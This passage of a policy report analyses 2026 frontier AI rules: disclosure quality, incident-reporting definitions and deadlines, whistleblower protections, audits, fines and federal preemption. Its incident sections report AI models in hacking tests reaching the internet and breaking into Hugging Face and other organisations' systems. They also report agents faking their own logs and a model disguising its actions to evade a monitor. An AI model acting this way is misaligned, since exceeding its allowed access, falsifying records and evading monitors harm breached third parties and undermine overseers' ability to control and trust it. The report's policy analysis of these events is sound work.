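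Readers can rarely check test results, because many of the tests are private and some need a version of the model without its safeguards, which OpenAI gives only to selected evaluators. An evaluator's own report is the best substitute. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) says that SecureBio got access to OpenAI's next flagship on 26 October, had first findings on 30 October and produced a final report on 13 November, four days before release. With the separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. Outsiders can tell from this account that the testing took place and changed the model, and roughly how long it lasted.

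### How complete companies' disclosures are

Researchers have mostly found that companies publish the required documents late and leave out the most useful details.

In January 2026, five months after the EU's duty to publish training summaries began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents on 242 questions, such as whether the provider had named itself and listed its datasets. The Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. It answered a question about the use of public data by stating that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to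 personal information".

The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the study's researchers work, has continued the count and had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began (AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). It gave most of them a C for transparency and between a C and a D for usefulness. Companies typically named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. The template includes a question about which web domains a company crawled, but no company had named specific sites. Some did not name their crawlers either, which makes it harder for website owners to block them.

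By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. Its preliminary list of models missing a summary had grown to 46. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and no summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above C+ on either measure. The best grades went to small European developers such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss project.

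These grades measure quality rather than compliance. The lab's method treats optional fields as mandatory, so a lawful summary could score badly. A company that trains only on licensed data also has less to disclose, which helped the image-model company Bria. Still, a summary that leaves out a crawler's name or a dataset's version is incomplete, however the lab weighs the omission.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) looked at a wider range of information from 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. The researchers changed their criteria between the two editions, which may account for some of the fall. The large American companies scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these firms want to avoid an embarrassingly low score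 but gain little from a high one, which would also explain why their training summaries so often get a C.

### Whether publication disciplines developers

The main argument for publication is that outsiders can use a company's own words to catch it breaking its promises. The Midas Project did this using only OpenAI's framework and system cards. Publication also lets the public see when a company changes its mind. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. These terms are vague, but every customer can see that the company now rates its own product as riskier than before. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) adds that disclosures give lawmakers evidence for better rules later, provided that government bodies can check them.

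None of these examples shows that publication made a model safer. The SecureBio case comes closest, but OpenAI fixed that problem after private testing, before anyone had published anything.

Critics who expect these laws to produce mere paperwork have good evidence. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examined the first responses to a separate California law on training data, AB 2013. Google covered all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, in one brief statement, while Anthropic tried to address every item the law lists. Readers could learn much about a particular product only from Anthropic's document. Enforcement may raise the number of documents more easily than their quality. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright in late August,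 including some that had not published a training summary. The lab's count then doubled by December, partly because companies had released more models, but the big developers' grades stayed low.

The objection about trade secrets is partly valid for training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* quotes the complaint that disclosure would give rivals a "roadmap" to how companies like xAI develop their models. A full list of sources and their proportions would help a competitor, but the name of a crawler would not, since a well-behaved crawler already identifies itself to the sites it visits. Fear of lawsuits probably explains some omissions better, because copyright owners could use a precise list of sources to sue. The objection is weaker for safety results, since SB 53 already allows redactions and under EU rules the most sensitive material goes to officials in confidence.

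Developers can also object that the state is forcing them to speak. This objection is stronger against a duty to give an opinion about catastrophe than against a duty to state a release date.

Lawmakers could make the reports more useful without requiring developers to reveal more secrets. They could require a developer to name each outside evaluator, give the dates and level of access, and let the evaluator publish its own account. They could also require the developer to state whether the model passed the compute threshold. These requirements would add a few lines to a system card and let others check several of the claims that readers now have to take on trust.

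## Reporting safety incidents and protecting employees who raise concerns

A transparency report describes a model on the day of its release. Developers must also tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong, whether months later or during testing, as in the best-known cases of 2026. How much the authorities learn depends mostly on how the law defines an incident.

### California's four kinds of incident

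SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
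- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

Deception by a model is the only type of incident that developers must report even if it causes no harm. They must report stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. Property damage alone can make a catastrophe reportable, but only if it exceeds $1 billion. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the weights of the world's most capable model, and the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

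An earlier version of California's bill covered more incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that the bill's sponsors made to answer opponents, one of which limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The law's section on employees still uses a slightly wider definition, which also counts the theft of model weights if it leads to property damage. New York and Illinois largely copied California's definitions, so their laws will have much the same gap when they take effect.

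### Deadlines, recipients and confidentiality

The EU deadlines below come from the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, as reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). They bind only companies that have signed that chapter.

| Rule and type of incident | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, any critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
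| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | State authorities |
| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
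| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same | The same |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | The same | The same |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | The same | The same |

The Code gives companies twice as long to report a death as to report a hacking incident. A likely reason is that an attack may still be spreading, so a warning in the first few days can protect other people. The Code also makes companies report when they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model was the cause, so they cannot wait until they are certain.

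A report to the AI Office describes the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response, and later adds a root cause analysis, including which safeguards failed. The company updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's reporting form need only cover four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

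California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Cal OES's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal where members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

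### The testing incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion involving "tens of thousands of automated actions", Fortune reported. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. According to the company's statement in Common Dreams, they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals for an internal test of hacking ability. The models were supposed to hack targets inside the test, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

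METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, also during hacking tests (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*). In this case, internet access had been left on by mistake. Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had hacked another company during a similar test, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). Public accounts of the three cases describe no deaths or injuries.

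A fourth case received less attention. According to the newsletter attacksurfaceai, OpenAI published a report about a model that staff were using internally the day before it linked itself to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had temporarily paused access after the model bypassed internal controls and, on a separate occasion, disguised its actions to evade a monitor.

| Incident | Reportable in California? | Reportable under the EU Code? | What could change the Californian answer |
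|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | No, according to a state official | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | A finding that the faked logs showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | No | Yes, if the access was serious | An injury, or evidence that the models deceived Anthropic |
| Meta model and another company | No | Meta has not signed the Code | An injury, or evidence that the model deceived Meta |
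| OpenAI model that evaded a monitor | Possibly | Not by itself, because no serious incident followed | A judgment on whether it materially increased the risk of catastrophe |

New York's law was not in force, but its definition would probably have given the same answers as California's. Its shorter, 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because it does not apply to incidents outside the definition.

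Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was right about three of the four kinds of reportable incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind, deception, is harder to judge, and METR's report, which describes the faked logs, came out after he testified.

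The exclusion from the reporting duty covers only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Mission Local describes it more broadly, as covering any incident during an evaluation. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. A falsified log is also a clear example of a deceptive technique that defeats monitoring.

The remaining question is catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an unsupervised cyberattack, which the statute lists as one of the ways a catastrophe could happen, and some of them hid evidence from their developer. OpenAI could argue that the attack was only a way to cheat on a test, that the company had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards, and that Hugging Face contained the attack. Even so, a cautious company would have filed a report once it knew about the logs.

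The model that evaded a monitor in ordinary internal use fits the definition more easily, because no evaluation was involved. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially increased risk, and the law sets no method for measuring that.

The reporting duty applies only to frontier models, so if the three models in the Anthropic case each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the company would not have had to report the incident even if someone had died.

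The EU Code counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, and a break-in to another company's live systems by hundreds of agents would be hard to call minor. The Code also defines "use" of a model to include use by the company that made it, so internal testing is not clearly exempt. For Anthropic, whether the incident counts as serious depends on what its models did once they had access, since briefly touching an outside server is less serious than copying customer records.

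Meta would have more room to argue that it need not report a cyberattack. Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to report serious incidents if its model poses systemic risk, but the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, infrastructure, property, the environment or fundamental rights, and the definition does not mention cyberattacks.

Mission Local also mentions a Reuters report linking OpenAI to an incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. This incident happened inside the EU, and the public did not hear about it until September. If it was a serious breach and OpenAI knew its models were involved, the company had five days under the Code to tell the AI Office.

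### When a company discovers an incident

All of these deadlines depend on when the developer learns of the incident. Suppose OpenAI realised on 20 July (an invented date) that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A report would have been due on 23 July under a 72-hour rule, on 25 July under the EU Code and on 4 August in California. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July would have met all three deadlines.

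The delay came before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down days earlier, KQED reported. OpenAI has also acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. A company that monitors its models poorly will discover incidents later and can lawfully report them later, so a reporting deadline that runs from discovery gives companies little reason to monitor more closely.

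The EU Code partly deals with this by having companies search for signs of incidents in media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell outsiders how to report problems. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies need to keep records before anything goes wrong, because by the time they notice an incident the evidence is scattered and easily overwritten. Keeping records early matters even more if the model has been editing its own logs.

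### How the authorities responded

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack. The state's Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53, telling Mission Local that the state had never meant companies to report every cybersecurity incident. But OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

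In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom of California told officials to advise on widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported. In November, the state recommended expanding incident reporting and giving officials the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

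The reporting rule will be difficult to draft. A definition based on escaping a test environment would miss Anthropic's models, which already had internet access and so didn't escape from anything. It would be simpler to require companies to report whenever a model accesses someone else's systems without authorisation, whether or not it had to escape first.

### What a regulator could learn from reports

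A regulator that receives reports from every developer can warn one company about another's mistake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed much the same failure within about three weeks. If OpenAI had reported the irregular activity it saw in May, officials could have asked every other developer to check whether its hacking tests were cut off from the internet. Nobody can know whether this would have prevented the later incidents, but the warning would have taken little effort to send.

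Regulators need to hear about near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, and a regulator can learn from them before anyone dies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, along with events that caused real harm, in line with the research literature on safety. It adds that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. California requires reports of near misses only if they involve deception. The EU Code defines a near miss, but companies report them only as background to a serious incident.

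Under-reporting is hard to detect because a regulator that receives no reports cannot tell whether there were no incidents or companies decided that none qualified. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The victim was the first to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion, and journalists uncovered the German one. Only large developers face a penalty for failing to report.

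Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting because the company chooses what outsiders see. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to 18 days of activity, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told Xinhua that a warning about an unreleased model's hacking skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it". A mandatory report with fixed questions would leave less room for such promotion. Still, the public learned far more from these voluntary disclosures than it would have from a confidential report under SB 53.

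Officials also need enough expertise to understand the reports. The Office of Emergency Services handles earthquakes and wildfires as well as AI. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the decisions that will shape California's system for years, and they want the state to ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents. Few people have this expertise, and the state competes with the companies it oversees to hire them. Since working on the Ziosi report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

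California's first annual summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed. If companies have read the definition as narrowly as Snow did, the summary could contain almost nothing about a year in which three large developers' models broke into other organisations' systems.

### The case for a narrow definition

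A broad reporting duty could produce more reports than a small office can review. When the UK's AI Security Institute ran hacking tests on seven models, it recorded 19 actions that clearly exceeded the limits of the tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters, and it found no evidence of real-world harm. A large developer may run such tests every week. If it had to report every forbidden action separately, officials might miss a serious one.

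Injury is also much easier to identify than "loss of control". Nearly every language model sometimes ignores an instruction, so a company facing penalties for missed reports would probably report everything. A broad reporting duty could even discourage testing, since the companies that look hardest for bad behaviour would have the most to report.

These are good reasons to treat near misses differently, but not to ignore them. Large developers already send California a confidential summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months. The state could require them to include a log of near misses, with a few lines on each, and keep the 15-day reporting deadline for actual harm, stolen weights and unauthorised access to outside systems. Officials could then search the log for patterns without having to respond to every entry.

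### Protection for employees

Sometimes only an employee knows about an incident. The newsletter attacksurfaceai reported that an anonymous OpenAI insider said "related incidents have been happening for a while". The account is unconfirmed, but it is an example of what a company's official reports might leave out.

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such a person for disclosing either of two things, or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure:

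- information that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- information that the developer has violated SB 53.

The employee needs reasonable cause for the belief but does not have to be right. The disclosure can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list omits journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, so an employee who used the office's incident portal would have to look for protection elsewhere in California law.

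These rules cover more models than the rest of the statute. They apply to dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A safety researcher could therefore warn the attorney general about a model even if the company does not have to publish a transparency report for it.

Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that anyone accused in a disclosure is not shown it. Anonymity may be hard to preserve, because if only six people saw a test result, anyone who knows the team will be able to tell who complained about it.

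An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if they win, a court can make the company pay their legal fees. The employee has to show that unlawful retaliation more likely than not contributed to, say, a dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, which matters because a trial may take years.

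SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees with safety roles but leaves out other employees and contractors. Suppose an engineer who trains models, and has no safety role, learns that a new model is alarmingly good at biology, but the company's framework allows the release. SB 53 would not protect the engineer for disclosing this, although it would protect a safety evaluator who made the same disclosure. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but in this case the company has not broken the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility, and the Assembly committee's analysis confirms that the sponsors removed contractors. "Illusion" is too strong a word, because the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer. But AI companies use many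 contractors to test their models, and some of them will see problems before the staff do.

Most of the frameworks that CSIS compared protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act does not, but the state's labour law already protects employees, former employees and individual contractors, whether or not they have a safety role, if they tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act similarly protects employees who report such dangers. The engineer in the example would therefore be better protected in New York or Chicago than in San Francisco, where more of the leading developers have their offices.

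The EU relies on its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to violations of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. The directive protects reports of breaches of law, rather than reports of danger alone. But Article 55 of the AI Act makes mitigating systemic risk a legal duty, so an employee who knows the company has left a serious danger unaddressed will often have a breach to report.

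## Outside audits, penalties and challenges to the laws

Outsiders can check little of what developers publish or report about their own safety work. Illinois will be the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor to check it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that California and New York require no such audit. An earlier version of New York's law did, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

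### What the Illinois auditor checks

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Under the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, the audit covers the section of the Act on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor would not directly check whether the company told the state about each incident, only whether it followed its own procedure for handling them.

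This audit covers the company's compliance rather than the model's safety. In the earlier example, the developer's framework calls for extra safeguards at a fourfold increase in success on a biology task, and its study finds a threefold one. The auditor would check that the company ran the promised study, compared the result with its threshold and summarised both honestly. If it did, the auditor could sign a clean report even though the model triples people's success rate. The auditor does not have to run any tests. The Act gives auditors access to all "materials" they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but does not mention access to the model.

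A compliance audit can still find things that a system card doesn't reveal. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. If a framework lets the head of safety delay a launch, an auditor can ask how often that has happened and read the meeting records. The auditor also sees what the company removed from its public documents, and so can tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result.

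The audit report must describe any material departures from the requirements, explain them and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask to see the report, the company can still give them the redacted version, so they would probably need a formal investigation to get the rest. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the 30 days start whenever the company receives the report.

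### Who is qualified, and against what standard

The Illinois Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify through its contractors. Accountants are good at tracing a decision through a company's records, but few could tell a thorough jailbreak test from a weak one. Organisations that test models, such as METR and SecureBio, can judge the tests but are less practised at tracing decisions through records. A mixed team would make sense, but the Act does not require one. It also creates no licence for auditors, so in practice the developer decides who is competent, unless the attorney general objects.

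The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, professional bodies publish detailed standards on how much evidence an auditor needs and when to refuse to sign, but frontier AI safety has no standards as settled as these. For now, auditors mainly judge a company against its own framework, so a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass. If a company has promised only to "consider" delaying a release, it can keep that promise by considering a delay and then releasing the model on schedule.

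Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the findings. An auditor could not own shares in the developer, but the Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells the developer consulting services could do the audit. The developer also picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Illinois could reduce this problem by requiring developers to change auditors every few years.

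Developers can make auditors work on company premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions are sensible for test results about pathogens, but if developers applied them to everything, auditors would find it hard to show later how they reached their conclusions.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. The audit independently verifies the company's procedures, but nobody has to verify that the model is safe.

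### The White House accord and its deadlines

The White House accord of September 2026 sets a harder test than the Illinois audit. In the third of its four layers, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company has effective controls for monitoring its models during both training and deployment, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that followed its written procedure exactly might pass the Illinois audit even if its monitor missed half of a model's break-in attempts, but it should not pass an audit under the accord.

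The accord is only two pages long and originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the six signatories (SpaceX represented its AI business, xAI), and the White House published a set of dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
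- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The deadline for hiring the auditors oddly falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards for the controls they will assess. An auditor who helped write those standards would later be judging their own work. The board committees may also meet before the auditors have found anything, and would then hear mostly from the company's own managers. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meetings by that date.

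| | Illinois audit | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with fines | Voluntary |
| What the auditor assesses | Compliance with the framework and related duties, and internal controls | Whether the company's safety controls work |
| When the company must hire an auditor | From 1 January 2028 | By 31 December 2026 |
| When the auditor must finish | No date | No date |
| What the company must publish | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing, under the December commitments |
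| Who follows up on the findings | The attorney general, if they show a violation | A committee of the company's board |

The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, and both sides can learn what a useful audit involves. But a company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive a damning report in the summer and keep it within the firm without breaking any of these commitments. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

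### What the EU's AI Office can do

The European Commission's AI Office can investigate models itself, so the Commission does not have to rely on an auditor chosen by the developer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's escalating powers. The office can demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model through an API and to its source code.

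If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to comply or to reduce the risk. In an extreme case, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a structured dialogue with the company. The Commission can then make what the company offers to do legally binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the fine could be 15% of a year's sales. The 3% ceiling for large companies is lower than the ceilings in the EU's rules for online platforms (6%) and data protection (4%). But the Commission imposes AI fines itself, while 27 national authorities of very uneven quality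 enforce the data protection rules.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers, according to Mätzler. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

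The Commission sharpened its tone after the summer's hacking incidents. On 11 September, a spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a withdrawal.

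Four months is too soon to call this a failure. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of gaining similar powers over them, but fined none of them in the first year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

The EU may have too few staff to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the EU's safety code had asked for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit, and a Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the code covers 5 to 15 companies, as its chairs assumed, a staff of 36 leaves two to seven people per company to read its safety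 reports, follow up its incidents and test its models. By October, the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

A shortage of staff weakens the office's strongest powers most. A few lawyers can request documents from thirty companies, but to withdraw a model from the market, the office would have to show that the model was dangerous, probably against the company's own experts and later in court. To do that, it would need people who had tested the model thoroughly.

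### Penalties in the three states

State fines are far smaller. The comparison below draws on the Illinois bill and on an alert about that law from Wilson Sonsini (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
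| Who can seek it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Can members of the public sue under the law? | Not for the fines; safety employees can sue over retaliation | No | No |

Illinois can fine a company for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about risk, skipping the audit, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. A critical audit report is not itself a violation, though it may describe one. Unlike the other two laws, California's does not expressly rule out private suits, but it lets only the attorney general seek fines.

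For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. The maximum in any of the three states is $1 million for a first violation, or about ten minutes' revenue, and $3 million for a repeat violation, or about half an hour's revenue.

A state could seek a larger penalty by counting several violations. If an Illinois court found that a company had broken the law 30 times, the maximum would be $1 million plus 29 times $3 million, or $88 million. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so a company that ignored part of its framework for a month might have committed one violation or 30.

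These amounts are too low to deter a large company with a lot to gain. Suppose that releasing a model a month early, in breach of its framework, would earn the company an extra $100 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. The maximum EU fine would outweigh the gain if the company thought it had more than a 7% chance of paying it. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules. Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act set higher fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

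A state case could still hurt a company beyond the fines. If a court found that a developer had broken its own safety promises, customers would notice, and an injured person could use the finding in an ordinary negligence claim. The three laws probably rely more on these consequences than on the fines.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their frontier AI laws until January 2027.

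The states have also assigned the work to different kinds of agencies. California gave it to an emergency office that has many other duties. New York put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises cybersecurity at financial institutions. Illinois chose its emergency management agency, which can charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law. If that cost were $5 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million, the same as the maximum fine for a first violation. These fees could fund technical staff without a yearly dispute over the state budget.

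### The federal attempt to displace state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI in place of "50 discordant State ones". The order could not repeal any state law, because federal law that overrides conflicting state law has to come from Congress or from an agency using powers that Congress gave it. Otherwise, the administration has to persuade a court that the state law is unconstitutional or put pressure on the state in some other way.

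The order uses all of these approaches. It directs a Justice Department task force to sue states. The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws for the task force and write rules that could cut off broadband funding to states with certain AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The order also directs the Federal Trade Commission to look at state laws that might force models to give false answers, but this provision is aimed at rules on bias and has little to do with frontier safety.

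*Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that the Commerce Department had missed its deadlines for the list and the funding rules. The FCC's work was due to start 90 days after the list, so it was delayed too. As of July, the federal government had not challenged the California or New York law, according to Wilson Sonsini.

The threat did not stop other states from acting either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Illinois passed its law in May 2026 with sponsors from both parties, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The order may have made some lawmakers more cautious, but the Illinois law goes further than California's.

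Wilson Sonsini thinks the Illinois law may be the most exposed to a federal challenge because it requires an external audit. The White House has since made that challenge harder to argue by asking six of the largest AI companies to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. It would now struggle to convince a judge that hiring one in 2028 is an unreasonable burden.

### The constitutional arguments

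**Interstate commerce.** The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against firms from other states, or impose burdens on trade between states that far outweigh the benefits to its own residents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the federal government to argue that New York's standards effectively control how a developer manages its model everywhere.

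This argument looks weak against the present laws. They treat a developer from Texas the same as one from California, and they mainly require documents and reports, which do not stop a developer from doing anything in Texas. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all of the farmers affected were in other states. The argument has some merit, because a developer trains one model for the whole country, while a farmer can raise some animals to one state's standard and the rest to another's. A state licensing system for models would be easier to challenge, as would the ban on unreasonably risky releases that New York dropped.

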